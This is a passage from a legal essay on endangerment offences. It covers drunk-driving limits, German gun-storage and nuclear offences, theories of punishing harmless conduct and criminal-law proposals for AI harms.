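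*Utah's Stricter 0.05 BAC Limit Significantly Reduces Drunk Driving Fatalities* (Li, Fell and colleagues, 2026) examined deaths, which are much harder to hide. Alcohol-related deaths fell significantly more in Utah than in the six adjoining states, while other road deaths showed no such change. The decline extended to drivers far above the new limit. But the main before-and-after comparison used only crashes from 2016 and 2019, so it leaves out the worse years that followed.

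If the law did work, it probably worked more by making drivers think before they set out than by catching those with readings between the old and new limits. KSL's *Utah has the strictest DUI law in the country* found that only 6 per cent of drunk-driving arrests in 2024 fell in that range. The average reading among those arrested was 0.15.

Evidence from other countries suggests that the effect of a lower limit depends on enforcement. *An evaluation of the effects of lowering blood alcohol concentration limits* cites an Australian study in which fatal accidents fell by 8 per cent in New South Wales and 18 per cent in Queensland after each state lowered the limit from 0.08 to 0.05. A comparison of 15 European countries linked limits of 0.05 or lower to 7.4 per cent fewer deaths per distance driven, but the figure fell to 4.3 per cent and was no longer statistically significant once the analysis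 allowed for random breath testing. Scotland made the same cut in 2014, and accidents did not fall relative to England and Wales, possibly because the police did not increase testing. The evidence that lowering the limit saves lives is therefore weaker than the evidence that punishing drivers at the limit makes them less likely to reoffend.

### What made the line possible

Measurement came before the fixed legal limit. Until breath-testing machines arrived in the 1950s, American police relied mainly on roadside sobriety tests and their own experience. In Hansen's data, two readings from the same driver differ on average by only 0.0008. A test costs little, takes minutes and means the same thing whoever administers it, so courts can handle many drunk-driving cases without experts disputing each one.

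The reading must also indicate danger, and with other drugs it often does not. In Virginia Beach, drivers who tested positive for THC, the active substance in cannabis, at first seemed 25 per cent more likely to crash than drivers who tested negative for drugs. *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk* (Lacey, Kelley-Baker and colleagues, 2016), the full report on the study, found that the difference disappeared after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and alcohol. The adjusted ratio was 1.00, with a margin of uncertainty from 0.83 to 1.22. Cannabis can still impair driving, as Compton and Berning stress, but some drug tests stay positive for days or weeks after use, so a positive result is weak evidence of a driver's present condition. German courts have therefore never set a drug level that conclusively proves unfitness to drive. Under section 316, the prosecution must prove a drugged driver's impairment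 from other evidence.

Alcohol's effect is also stable over time. In the statistics behind the 1966 expert report, the danger of a fatal accident was three times the sober level for drivers with 0.6 to 0.7 per mille, and six times for those with 1.0 to 1.1. Almost half a century later, Compton and Berning used a different method in another country and estimated about three and six times the sober risk at roughly the same levels. The two sets of figures measure different kinds of accident, so the match is partly luck. Still, human bodies react to alcohol much as they did in 1966, so a limit based on old data remains usable.

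Researchers could measure the risk of drunk driving because they had plenty of crashes to study. People make millions of car journeys every day, some of them while drunk, and most crashes kill nobody. One medium-sized city produced 2,682 usable crashes in 20 months, though even that sample included few drivers with blood alcohol levels between 0.05 and 0.08. When a feared event is rare or has never happened, as with the worst dangers people associate with AI, nobody can draw a risk curve from experience, and a legislature has to set its line by tests and expert judgement.

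## When does keeping or running something dangerous become an offence in itself?

A gun or a reactor stays dangerous for as long as it exists, whereas a drunk driver is a danger only while driving. Many people and companies may lawfully have a gun or a reactor. Legislators can require these holders to take specific precautions, and make it a crime not to take them, instead of banning possession.

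### Storing guns in Germany

Section 36 of the German Weapons Act requires anyone who has weapons or ammunition to take "the necessary precautions" to stop them from going missing or falling into the wrong hands. Because that phrase is vague, a government ordinance supplies the details. Polizei Münster's leaflet *Die sichere Aufbewahrung von Schusswaffen und Munition nach dem WaffG* (2020) summarises them. Owners must keep licensed guns unloaded in a safe of resistance grade 0 or I under the standard DIN/EN 1143-1. A grade 0 safe may hold any number of rifles and shotguns, but only five handguns if it weighs less than 200 kilograms and ten if it weighs more. A grade I safe may hold any number of handguns as well.

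The owner must also prove to the authorities that the storage is safe, for example with a receipt or photographs of the safe and its certification plate. The Act, as reproduced in Bayerisches Innenministerium's *Waffengesetz (WaffG)* (2002), requires owners to let inspectors into the rooms where they keep their guns. Inspectors may enter living quarters against the owner's will only to prevent an urgent danger.

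An owner who breaks the storage rules commits a regulatory offence punishable by a fine of up to 10,000 euros. The breach becomes a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, if it creates a danger that a gun or ammunition will go missing or that someone unauthorised will get access to it. In either case the owner will usually lose all their weapons licences, because the authorities regard people who store guns badly as unreliable.

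In March 2009, a 17-year-old killed 15 people in Winnenden and nearby Wendlingen, Germany, with a pistol that his father had left unsecured in a bedroom. A court later convicted the father of negligent killing, but if nobody had died, he would have faced at most a regulatory fine for storing the pistol improperly. Braun (2011), in *Waffengesetz 2009*, lists a new criminal offence of improper storage, section 52a, among that year's changes to German weapons law.

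In 2017 Parliament moved the offence from section 52a to section 52(3), number 7a. Section 52a now applies only to people still using certain older safes that they were already using before 6 July 2017. Under the current text, which the legal publisher Haufe reproduces, the prosecution must prove that the accused failed to take a firearm precaution named in the ordinance, or took it wrongly or too late, and that this caused the danger. It must also prove intention, because subsection 4, which lists the weapons offences that a person can commit negligently, does not include this one.

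Suppose a hunter who lives alone leaves a rifle on the kitchen table overnight, behind a locked front door. That is a regulatory offence, and a court might well find no crime beyond it. If the hunter's teenage grandchildren are staying the night and know where the rifle is, the hunter has probably committed a crime too, even if the teenagers sleep until morning. But if the hunter meant to lock the rifle away and forgot, the only penalties are a fine and the loss of the licence.

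The offence of storing a gun unsafely is structured like a concrete endangerment offence, except that the danger to be proved comes one step earlier. The prosecution has to show that the gun could easily have been lost or taken, not that anyone was nearly shot. This also makes intention easier to prove. A drunk driver may honestly fail to foresee a near miss, whereas someone who leaves a pistol in an unlocked drawer in a family home knows almost everything that makes it dangerous.

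### What American storage laws achieve

Child-access prevention laws make adults liable for letting children get hold of guns. The Trace (2020), a news site that covers gun violence, counted some form of these laws in 29 American states and Washington, D.C., in January 2020. They differ in how early they apply. Massachusetts has one of the strictest, under which prosecutors can charge an owner if a child could have got at a gun, even if none did.

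In January, RAND (2026) published the fifth and last scheduled edition of its review of American gun-policy research, which draws on 207 studies and covers 18 types of law. According to Napoletano (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*, child-access laws have the strongest and most consistent evidence of any policy in the review. RAND gives its highest rating, "supportive", to the finding that they reduce firearm suicides, unintentional shootings and firearm homicides among children and adolescents. According to RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows and Supports Laws Intended to* (2023), it had already given that rating in 2020 to the finding that the laws reduce intentional and unintentional gun injuries and deaths among children, so the result has held up as more studies have come in.

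The rating reflects confidence that the laws help, not how many lives they save. Simply comparing states with and without these laws would be misleading, because states also differ in how many people own guns. RAND finds that 60 per cent of the variation in suicide rates between states is associated with household gun ownership.

It is less certain how the laws work. The obvious explanation is that they lead owners to lock up their guns. Oliphant, Degli Esposti and colleagues (2026) set out to examine whether this is so in *Child access prevention laws and firearm storage in the US*, using survey answers from 2,264 gun owners. If storage were much the same with and without the laws, something else would have to explain the fall in deaths.

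Napoletano reports that the evidence is strongest for laws aimed at negligent gun storage, and that laws that only assign blame after someone is hurt have less effect. This supports intervening before anyone is hurt. It also casts some doubt on Germany's decision to make bad storage a crime only when it is intentional, since much of it is careless. Careless owners in Germany face fines and the loss of their licences, which may be enough to deter people who want to keep hunting.

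### Running a reactor, supplying a part, putting up a building

The table compares the gun-storage offence with three provisions of the German *Criminal Code* that apply similar ideas to industrial hazards. It gives the maximum sentence for each offence when it is committed intentionally and nobody is hurt.

| Offence | What the person does wrong | Danger the prosecution must prove | Where the standard comes from | Maximum sentence |
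|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons Act, section 52(3) no. 7a | Leaves out a storage precaution | A gun or ammunition may go missing or be open to unauthorised access | Government ordinance and safe grades | 3 years |
| Criminal Code, section 327(1) | Runs a nuclear facility without a permit | None | The permit requirement | 5 years |
| Criminal Code, section 312 | Makes or supplies a defective nuclear facility, or defective parts for one | Radiation or nuclear fission endangers a person or valuable property | Technical rules and specifications | 5 years |
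| Criminal Code, section 319 | Builds or demolishes in breach of accepted engineering rules | Someone's life or limb is in danger | Practice in the building trades | 5 years |

The prosecution has the least to prove under section 327. A company that runs a reactor without the required permit, or after the authority has issued an enforceable ban, commits the offence however well it runs the plant. The section also covers dismantling or substantially altering a nuclear facility without a permit. These prohibitions probably matter more now, since Germany switched off its last nuclear power stations in April 2023. An operator who negligently fails to realise that a permit is necessary still faces up to three years in prison.

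The operator is usually a company, and German criminal law punishes only human beings. Section 14 of the Code therefore extends liability to the company's directors and to anyone the owner has put in charge of all or part of the business. A director can be liable even if the permit requirement applied only to the company.

Section 312 concerns the supplier. Suppose a manufacturer knowingly delivers a cracked cooling valve to a reactor. If inspectors find the crack while the valve is still in the warehouse, no concrete danger has arisen, although the manufacturer may be guilty of an attempt. If the valve goes into service and fails, and the reactor nearly exposes its staff to radiation, the offence is complete. The section does not define "defective", so a court would have to compare the valve with its specifications and the technical rules for reactor parts.

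Section 319 applies to anyone who breaches "generally accepted" engineering rules while planning, managing or carrying out building or demolition work, and endangers someone by doing so. A site manager who removes the props under a fresh concrete ceiling too early commits the offence if the ceiling collapses just after the workers have left for lunch. If the person breached the rules and caused the danger through negligence, the maximum sentence is two years.

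### Borrowed rules

None of these provisions fully describes what it forbids. Section 327 does not set out how to run a reactor safely, and section 319 does not specify how thick a ceiling should be. German lawyers call criminal law's dependence on permits and other administrative rules *Verwaltungsakzessorietät*. It lets parliament draw on knowledge it lacks and avoid amending the Code whenever engineers learn something new, but it also means that people outside parliament decide part of what counts as a crime.

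A statute's wording determines how up to date a precaution must be. In 1978, in a case about the fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, the Federal Constitutional Court explained the usual phrases. The "generally accepted rules" in section 319 reflect what most practitioners already think is right, so they always lag behind developments. The "state of the art", which the interior ministry must consider when it writes the rules for gun safes, includes advanced methods that the trade has yet to adopt widely. The Atomic Energy Act requires the precautions that current science considers necessary, and if nobody can yet build them, the authority must refuse the permit.

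The offence with the strictest of these standards is also the simplest to apply. Under section 327, the authority has to work out what science requires before it grants a permit, so the operator and the criminal court only need to know whether there is a valid one. Under section 319, a court often has to settle the technical question afterwards, with the help of experts who may disagree. A permit offence therefore gives companies clearer warning, but only if the authority has the expertise to make the decision well.

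It also gives companies a reason to mislead the authority. Section 330d of the Code partly closes this loophole for environmental and nuclear offences by treating a permit obtained through threats, bribery, collusion, or false or incomplete information as no permit. The "permit shield" still protects anyone who obtained a permit honestly.

### When the standard is missing or late

Even detailed rules can have gaps. The Act and the ordinance regulate gun safes closely, but, as the gun trade association VDB points out, neither mentions where to keep the key. An owner could buy a certified safe, leave its key in a desk drawer and believe they had done everything required.

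In August 2023 the higher administrative court of North Rhine-Westphalia decided otherwise. LKA NRW's *FAQ Urteil OVG NRW zu den Anforderungen an Waffenschränke* (2024), a guide from the state's criminal police office, explains that owners who are not carrying the key to their gun cabinet must keep it in a container that meets the same legal standard as the cabinet, because the guns are only as secure as the place where the key is kept. The court drew this rule from the existing law, so many owners had been in breach for years without knowing it.

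The owner in that case had broken the rule too, but the court did not consider him unreliable. No higher court had spelled out the requirement before, and the interior ministry had not used its power to do so. The authorities then took the unusual step of writing to every gun owner in the state, and they now expect them to know the rule. The judgment left open where owners should keep the keys to older safes that they may still use. LKA NRW reports that the authorities accept a combination safe of the same old grade. The wider law may change again, since the federal government was still evaluating it in October 2026, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Stand der Evaluierung des Waffenrechts* (2026).

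It is less clear whether a badly kept key can lead to a criminal conviction. LKA NRW warns only that a public prosecutor might open an investigation. The crime requires the breach of a precaution set out in the ordinance, which does not mention keys. A prosecutor could argue that a safe is not really locked if anyone can reach the key, but under section 1 of the *Criminal Code* a court can punish an act only if the law already made it punishable when it was committed. The accused could also plead an unavoidable mistake about the law, which excludes guilt. That defence has become hard to sustain in North Rhine-Westphalia since the letters went out.

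New technology creates a larger gap. If an architect uses an untried building method, there may be no generally accepted rule for it. General rules still apply, such as the need to check that a structure can carry its load, but the prosecution will struggle to show that the architect breached anything more specific. Section 319 is therefore weakest for the least familiar methods, where mistakes are perhaps most likely. A permit requirement avoids this problem because the operator has to wait until the authority is satisfied. The drawback is delay, and an operator who starts up early commits the offence even if the permit would have come a week later.

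Standards can also become outdated after people have relied on them. When Germany raised the requirements for gun safes in 2017, it let owners and some heirs keep using the old ones. That was fair to people who had bought what the law then required, but it leaves some guns in safes that would be unlawful for a new gun owner to use. Under section 36(6), the authority can order better protection in an individual case, for instance because of the number of guns or their location.

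### The missing precaution

A licensed hunter keeps a rifle in an unlocked wardrobe, in a house full of visitors. Someone without a licence keeps the same rifle in a perfect safe. Each faces up to three years in prison, but for different wrongs. The unlicensed owner has committed a possession offence, however secure the safe. The hunter may keep the rifle, and would have committed no offence if it had been locked away. The offence is endangerment rather than possession when the holder is entitled to the thing and the wrong is the missing precaution. Endangerment can still lead to a possession offence, because a hunter who loses the licence over bad storage must give up the rifle, and keeping it after that is illegal possession.

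An offence of this kind would suit poorly secured model weights. A developer could lawfully keep the weights of a dangerous model, but would commit an offence by leaving them where an outsider, or an employee with no need for them, could copy them. The prosecution would have to prove a danger of theft, which security experts can judge from the company's defences, rather than a danger that a thief would make a weapon. The reasoning about safe keys also applies, since encrypted weights are only as secure as the passwords and access keys that unlock them. But unlike a gun thief, someone who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the company may never notice, and nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. The offence would also need a security standard as definite as the grades for safes, and that standard would probably go out of date much faster. A storage rule would not naturally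 cover a developer who publishes the weights on purpose, which is closer to handing a gun to someone without a licence, a separate offence under the Weapons Act.

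## Is it fair to punish conduct that endangered nobody?

A person can go to prison for keeping an unlicensed gun in a perfect safe or for driving home drunk along an empty road, even though neither act put anyone at risk. The legislature had good reason to ban both, since unlicensed guns and drunk drivers kill people. But a court that sentences someone for one such act needs to be able to say what that person did wrong.

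### Presumed danger

The older answer is that the law presumes the danger, and Austria's Supreme Court still reasons this way about arson. It held that once someone has fulfilled every element of the offence, including starting a large fire, the law irrebuttably presumes that others were in danger (OGH 2020).

Many presumptions let a court accept something that is probably true without proof, unless the accused shows that their own case was different. A conclusive presumption cannot be rebutted, so people can be convicted even if they could prove that the presumed fact is false in their case. If danger justifies the punishment, these people are punished for a danger that did not exist. The objection carries particular weight in Germany, where the Federal Constitutional Court (1994) derives the principle of no punishment without fault from the constitution's guarantee of human dignity.

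Cerezo Mir, in *Los delitos de peligro abstracto en el ámbito del Derecho penal*, treats danger as only the legislature's motive for creating an abstract endangerment offence, not as an element of the offence. The court therefore does not have to presume, as a fiction, that the accused's conduct was dangerous. But an accused person who endangered nobody can still ask why they should go to prison because other people's conduct is dangerous.

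### A driver who knows she is safe

Duff distinguishes explicit from implicit endangerment. An explicit endangerment offence mentions the danger in its definition, so the prosecution has to prove it. *The Ontological Problem of Risk and Endangerment in Criminal Law* (2011) finds many such offences in penal codes, including offences that refer to "endangering" or "jeopardizing" someone, or to creating a risk. An implicit endangerment offence, such as speeding, does not mention danger in its definition, although danger is the reason for the offence.

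This does not quite match the German division into concrete and abstract offences. A driver who rounds a blind corner on the wrong side of the road is guilty of dangerous driving in England even if nothing is coming. The endangerment is explicit, because the prosecution must prove that the driving was dangerous. German theorists would still call the offence abstract, because no particular person was at risk.

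Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, criticise Duff's earlier talk of implicit endangerment because it hides a difference between offenders. Suppose three people drive after drinking the same amount, which puts them over the legal limit:

- Anna's reactions have slowed, so she creates a risk to others.
- Ben happens to be fit to drive but does not know it. He takes a risk, like the motorist at the blind corner.
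- Clara has taken tests which show that this much alcohol does not affect her driving. She neither creates nor takes an unreasonable risk.

Punishing Anna and Ben is fairly easy to defend, but punishing Clara is harder. Calling her drive "abstract endangerment" does not make it dangerous. Germany's high limit of 1.1 per mille largely avoids the problem, but a lower limit catches more people like Clara.

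The German criminal lawyer Kindhäuser (1989) offers one explanation of what Clara did wrong. In *Gefährdung als Straftat*, he argues that abstract endangerment offences involve a harm of their own, the loss of justified security. People can use their bodies and belongings freely only if they have good reason to rely on others not to threaten them. A cyclist who cannot count on drivers being sober has to stay at home or ride in fear, whether or not a drunk driver ever comes past. Because the security must be justified, groundless anxiety does not count as a loss of it.

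This explains why Clara's knowledge that she is safe might not excuse her, since the cyclist has no way of knowing it. The theory is weaker when nobody finds out about the drive. If Clara drives home unseen at three in the morning, it is hard to name anyone whose security she has reduced. Drunk driving makes roads feel unsafe because many people do it, and one secret drive adds almost nothing to that feeling.

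Kindhäuser (2017), in *Derecho penal de la seguridad*, also warns that criminal law cannot protect society from the dangers of technical progress without cutting back, or even giving up, essential parts of the liberal state. The points of tension he lists include weaker requirements of proof, blurred individual guilt and symbolic legislation.

Duff and Marshall's explanation starts instead from the need for a rule. Advice to drink sensibly would not be enough, because careless drivers would ignore it, conscientious ones would disagree about how much is safe, and drivers tend to overrate their competence. The legislature therefore sets a fixed limit, knowing that it will also restrict some people who could safely drink more. If the limit prevents harm efficiently and does not burden those people unreasonably, they owe it to their fellow citizens to obey. Clara did wrong by breaking a justified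 rule, even if she endangered nobody.

This is the more convincing account of Clara's case because it does not require actual or presumed danger. The state can openly tell her that it needs the limit to control other drivers. But breaking a rule is a much less serious wrong than endangering someone, so it justifies less punishment. Duff and Marshall accept that a sentence for exceeding the limit should not assume that the driver was impaired unless the prosecution has proved it.

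Duff and Marshall also claim only that there is good reason to criminalise such breaches, not that a legislature must always do so. An administrative fine may be the better response, such as the one Germany imposes for driving at lower alcohol levels. They also think the duty to obey depends on the quality of the rule, so their argument would not support a badly designed or needlessly burdensome one.

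### Harm that comes through other people

Clara at least controls her own car. In other cases, harm would follow only if somebody else also acted. In *Extending the Harm Principle* (1996), von Hirsch calls both these cases and abstract endangerment "remote harms", and asks when it is fair to impute the eventual harm to the person who acted first.

Some remote harms depend on another person's later choice. If someone leaves a gun and ammunition in a parked car, nobody gets hurt unless a thief takes the gun and fires it. A strict individualist would blame only the thief, unless the owner was involved in the thief's plan, for instance by leaving the gun there to help. Duff and Marshall suggest that citizens may also have some duty not to make serious crimes easy. Since people would disagree about how far that duty goes, they see a case for detailed rules on who may have a gun and how to store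 it.

Other harms accumulate, as when many households' rubbish pollutes a river. Each household contributes a little to the damage, so it is easier to hold it responsible for the harm than to hold a gun owner responsible when a thief shoots someone with the stolen gun. The case for punishing one household rests partly on fairness, because that household dumps its rubbish while relying on its neighbours not to.

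Requiring that a harm be fairly imputable to the person punished sets a useful limit on how early the law can intervene. *The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms* objects to punishing people merely for influencing the independent choices of others. Its example is laws against passive begging, which some supporters defend on the theory that visible disorder attracts more serious criminals. A beggar gives a robber neither a weapon nor any help. A person who leaves a loaded pistol within a stranger's reach provides a means of killing, and could avoid this by locking the pistol in a drawer. The harm is remote in both cases, but only the gun owner has done something that could fairly make them share the blame.

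### The price of a flat ban

A fixed rule also restricts people who would never have caused harm, and there can be many of them. Suppose 1,000 households in a dry region want to burn their garden waste. A fire would probably spread to a neighbour's house in 50 of the gardens and would be harmless in the other 950. Each household judges its own garden correctly 80 per cent of the time, and lights a fire only if it thinks this is safe.

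| Approach | Dangerous fires lit | Dangerous fires prevented | Harmless fires given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each household decides | 10 | 40 | 190 |
| Flat ban that everyone obeys | 0 | 50 | 950 |

Compared with individual judgement, the ban prevents 10 more dangerous fires, but 760 more households give up a harmless one. The ban is therefore worthwhile if preventing one dangerous fire matters more than sparing 76 households the inconvenience. In general, a ban restricts *a*(1 − *p*) / ((1 − *a*)*p*) more harmless cases for each extra dangerous one it prevents, where *p* is the share of cases that are dangerous and *a* is the accuracy of people's judgement.

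Suppose taking the waste to a tip costs each household 20 euros. The ban then costs 1,520 euros for each extra dangerous fire prevented. If such a fire has a one in ten chance of destroying a house worth 300,000 euros, its expected damage is 30,000 euros, and the ban is easily worthwhile. If the 1,000 were instead charcoal burners who would each lose 20,000 euros in income, the ban would cost 1.52 million euros per dangerous fire prevented, far more than the expected damage. Whether a ban is worthwhile can therefore depend as much on what people lose by obeying it as on how dangerous the conduct is.

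The result also depends on how well people judge the danger, especially those whose gardens are dangerous. If everyone were right 95 per cent of the time, the ban would restrict 361 harmless households for each extra dangerous fire prevented. But the households with dangerous gardens may be the worst judges, just as alcohol can make drivers overconfident. If only 40 per cent of them recognised the danger, 30 dangerous fires would go ahead without a ban, and a ban would stop about 25 harmless fires for each dangerous one it prevented.

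A ban can also fail because people disobey it or because the legislature misjudges the risk. If just 10 of the 50 dangerous households ignore the ban, it prevents no more dangerous fires than letting households judge for themselves. If only 5 of the 1,000 gardens are dangerous, the ban prevents one more dangerous fire than the households' own judgement would, and it stops 796 harmless ones.

Inspection may be better than either a flat ban or individual judgement. An inspector who is right 98 per cent of the time would wrongly approve one dangerous garden and refuse 19 harmless ones, leaving 931 households free to light a harmless fire. Duff and Marshall consider a similar exemption for drivers who pass an advanced test. They ask who would pay for it, since charging drivers for exemptions would give the rich another way out of the rules. They also point out that the original problem would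 remain, because someone who drives safely without taking the test still breaks a rule while endangering nobody.

The calculation can show that a ban does more good than harm, but not that everyone who breaks it deserves punishment. According to Duff and Marshall, the American legal philosopher Husak therefore proposes a "majoritarian condition", under which more than half of the people who commit an offence must actually cause harm or create an unjustified risk. If all 1,000 households ignored the burning ban, only 5 per cent of the offenders would be dangerous, so the offence would fail Husak's condition however much damage the fires could do. The share could be higher in practice if mainly reckless households broke the ban.

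A strict majority rule seems too rigid, since it treats a scorched fence and a burning town alike. It is more useful as a warning that, when most offenders endanger nobody, a legislature needs an unusually serious danger or an unusually light burden to justify the offence. Husak does not insist on an exemption for everyone who knows their conduct is safe, because legislators cannot always draft one. He calls the result "unfortunate" and would accept it only reluctantly.

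Alexander and Ferzan go further in *Crime and Culpability* (2009). They argue that people deserve punishment only for the risks they believe they are imposing, when their reasons do not justify those risks. Clara is innocent on this view. So are the ten households that light dangerous fires while honestly believing their gardens are safe, because Alexander and Ferzan reject punishment for negligence. Their theory gives harmless offenders the most protection, but under it the criminal law could not punish the overconfident people for whom a fixed rule is most necessary.

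### Small amounts of cannabis

In Germany, much of the criticism came from a group of Frankfurt criminal lawyers around Winfried Hassemer. In *Kennzeichen und Krisen des modernen Strafrechts* (1992), Hassemer objected that abstract endangerment offences make convictions easier because the prosecution no longer has to prove things such as a victim, damage and a causal link, and the accused loses the chance to contest them. Vague protected interests make this worse, because almost anything can count as a threat to "public health". He proposed moving many modern offences into a separate "intervention law", with milder sanctions than criminal law and fewer procedural guarantees.

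Kubiciel (2017), in *Libertad, instituciones, delitos de peligro abstracto*, expects the number of abstract endangerment offences in economic criminal law to grow in the short term, and argues that they can be permissible to protect institutions that preserve freedom. A legislature relying on this argument would still have to explain which institution the conduct threatens and how.

The Federal Constitutional Court tested many of these arguments in its 1994 cannabis decision (BVerfGE 90, 145). The drugs law at that time criminalised everything from trafficking to possession for personal use, with up to five years in prison for the basic offence. Several lower courts had asked whether this was constitutional, since someone who keeps a little hashish for their own use does not directly endanger anybody else.

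The court upheld the offences, holding that the legislature may, for general prevention, prohibit conduct that generally tends to cause danger, even if no concrete danger has arisen. A person who possesses cannabis might pass it on, and a person who buys it adds to demand. In von Hirsch's terms, the possible transfer depends on a later choice, while the added demand is an accumulative harm. The court also rejected the idea that offenders were merely disobeying administrative rules, because their acts threatened important public interests. Duff and Marshall would not need that claim to justify a conviction.

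But the court accepted that punishment could be excessive where someone had a small amount for occasional personal use and endangered no one else. Punishment could even push the offender further into the drug scene. The court left the offence in place but required prosecutors, as a general rule, to drop such cases. Possession at a school could be different, because it might put others at risk.

This solution spares many harmless people a trial without giving them a right to do what they did. Prosecutors and courts were already dropping about a quarter of drug cases from 1985 to 1987, and 80 to 90 per cent of the dropped cases involved small amounts of cannabis for personal use. But users still depend on the prosecutor's decision, and practice varied widely between the German states. The court told the states to make their practice substantially uniform. An exemption in the statute would have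 given users more certainty, but the court held that the constitution allows either approach.

The case also suggests that a legislature's view of danger can be unreliable. When the government proposed the law in the early 1970s, it thought it highly probable that cannabis led users to harder drugs. It also mentioned suspected genetic damage, based on research on pregnant rats, and expected firm results within about five years. By 1994 the court considered the health risks smaller than the legislature had assumed. In a 1990 survey, only 2.5 per cent of hashish users also took other illegal drugs.

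The court nevertheless found that significant risks remained and that the evidence did not settle whether prohibition or legalisation would work better. It left the choice to the legislature but required it to monitor the law's effects and learn from other countries. In 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court refused to reopen the question because the courts asking it to had shown no relevant change in the facts or the law. The following year, Parliament legalised possession of small amounts by adults. A duty to review gives harmless offenders limited protection if the courts are so reluctant to enforce it.

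### Proof that nobody was in danger

The law could also let the accused prove that the conduct was harmless. German courts have discussed this mainly in arson cases. Under section 306a of the *Criminal Code*, setting fire to a building that people live in carries at least a year in prison, whether or not anyone is inside.

In 1975, the BGH considered an exception to section 306a (BGHSt 26, 121, listed as "Hotel" in Universität Tübingen, 2025). It suggested that the section might not apply to a small hut or house that the arsonist could take in at a glance, provided the arsonist made certain, through "absolutely reliable" and complete checks, that the fire could not endanger anyone's life. The court has never decided whether to adopt this exception.

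The BGH (2013) returned to the question in the case of a man who started a fire in his rented bungalow to claim on his insurance. His partner and her two children were out. He lit various objects in a bedroom, closed the door and left. When he came back about 45 minutes later, the fire brigade had put out the fire. The trial court found that he had ruled out any danger to people with certainty, and convicted him only of ordinary arson and fraud.

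The BGH disagreed about the danger because, once he had left, he could not control whether his family came home or somebody else went in. The firefighters' arrival shows how little control he had. The BGH ordered a new trial, partly because the findings did not establish a completed arson. If the new court found that he had set fire to a home to commit the fraud, he would face at least five years in prison. The BGH did not accept that high minimum sentence as a reason to read section 306a more narrowly.

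*Lösungsskizze Fall 45–48 (§§ 306 ff.)* (Ströle, 2021), written for law students in Freiburg, sets out both sides of the dispute over whether section 306a should have an exception for conduct that certainly endangered nobody's life. Supporters argue that the section exists to protect people from unpredictable danger to life, so applying it where there was certainly no such danger serves no purpose. Opponents reply that the wording contains no exception and that the legislature has already classed the conduct as dangerous. They add that a drunk driver cannot plead that they were still able to drive safely. Even the supporters would limit the exception to small buildings, especially those with a single room.

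A legislature could presume that anyone over the alcohol limit is unfit to drive and let drivers prove otherwise. Duff and Marshall think it would have to do so if the offence were one of endangerment. But if the offence is breaking a justified rule, proof of safety is irrelevant, because a driver over the limit has broken the rule however well she drove. In practice, an exception for safe drivers would also encourage overconfident drivers to think it applied to them.

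The American Model Penal Code has a more general exception. Section 2.12 requires courts to dismiss a prosecution if the conduct "did not actually cause or threaten" the harm the offence exists to prevent, so individual offences do not need their own exceptions for harmless conduct. Read literally, it would also require a court to dismiss the case against Clara, which is a problem for any offence that relies on a fixed limit.

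A defence of proven harmlessness makes most sense when the penalty is severe, the proof is reliable and few people will wrongly expect to qualify. These conditions can hold for someone who burns down a one-room hut after checking that nobody is inside, and who stays to keep others away. They usually don't hold for a driver who claims after a police stop to have been fit to drive, and many drivers who would claim this are wrong.

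## What have criminal lawyers proposed for AI?

Criminal lawyers turned to endangerment offences for AI because they expected many AI accidents to fall outside the ordinary offences of killing and injuring. They took most of their examples from self-driving cars. *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* (Sachoulidou, 2024) reviews this debate and weighs two responses. One is to accept some AI harm in return for the technology's benefits. The other is to create a new endangerment offence of releasing a learning system without enough safeguards.

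### Why the ordinary offences may fail

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system that sets drug doses and keeps learning from patients' records. After a year it recommends a fatal overdose, and a nurse gives it. To convict anyone of negligent killing, the prosecution has to find a person who did something wrong and prove both that this caused the death and that the person could have foreseen it.

Sachoulidou thinks it makes no sense to blame or punish an AI system, because it has no self-awareness or free will. That leaves everyone who designed, trained, sold, monitored or used the system as a candidate for blame. Lawyers call having so many candidates the "problem of many hands". The same problem arises in large companies, and is one of the main arguments for making companies themselves criminally liable.

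The unpredictability of AI systems makes causation harder to prove. Even if an engineer made a mistake in training, the system may have picked up the fatal behaviour from records that arrived months later. A court could relax the rules on causation to convict someone, but Sachoulidou objects that this would use the person nearest the machine as a mere means of reducing impunity, and would rather accept that nobody is criminally responsible where the causal link really is missing.

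The engineer also knows that such systems sometimes fail, without knowing how this one will. The German criminal lawyer Susanne Beck, whom Sachoulidou cites, doubts that such general knowledge is enough for intention. The BGH took a similar view of the drunk driver who did not notice that he was on the wrong carriageway. Negligence requires less, but the engineer must at least have been able to foresee the result. Sachoulidou agrees with the Greek criminal lawyer Maria Kaiafa-Gbandi that a supervisor can be liable if the law requires them to watch how the system learns and to interrupt it when it becomes dangerous. Even then, the supervisor may have had too little time to react or stopped paying attention after long passive monitoring.

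Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez (2024) describe a "negligence dilemma" in *Discussion Paper on Criminal Liability Related to AI systems*. People who deploy an AI system can foresee that it might cause harm, but not how. If this excuses them, nobody is liable for what the system does, but if it doesn't, they are liable for everything that goes wrong, however careful they were.

Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez reject both conclusions. If a zoo manager lets a tiger out and it kills people in the street, the manager can't plead that tigers are uncontrollable. The unpredictability of AI is likewise a reason to take care. But criminal liability for every accident would be disproportionate, because individuals and society benefit from AI. The tiger analogy is a good answer to the claim that unpredictable behaviour is nobody's fault, but it helps less in deciding what care requires, because there is no agreement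 about how to contain a capable AI system as there is about caging a tiger.

### Permissible risk

The doctrine of permissible risk offers a way out of the dilemma. A socially useful activity is lawful despite its remaining risk if the people who carry it out take the required care. Cars kill people every day, but a manufacturer who builds them properly commits no crime by selling them. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez apply the idea to a chatbot that helps people find information. Deploying it could be an acceptable risk even if it produces a false and possibly defamatory statement once in 10,000 uses. They suggest that states might limit criminal liability to people who fall short of state-of-the-art standards or fail to take reasonable measures to control the risk.

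Sachoulidou would tolerate the remaining risk only while there is good reason to trust the required precautions. If they turn out not to control the danger, the law's tolerance of that risk should be reconsidered. Sachoulidou also considers requiring manufacturers to keep monitoring their systems after sale, citing the German criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf. Manufacturers can predict and reduce risks better than users can, and they often continue to update the product.

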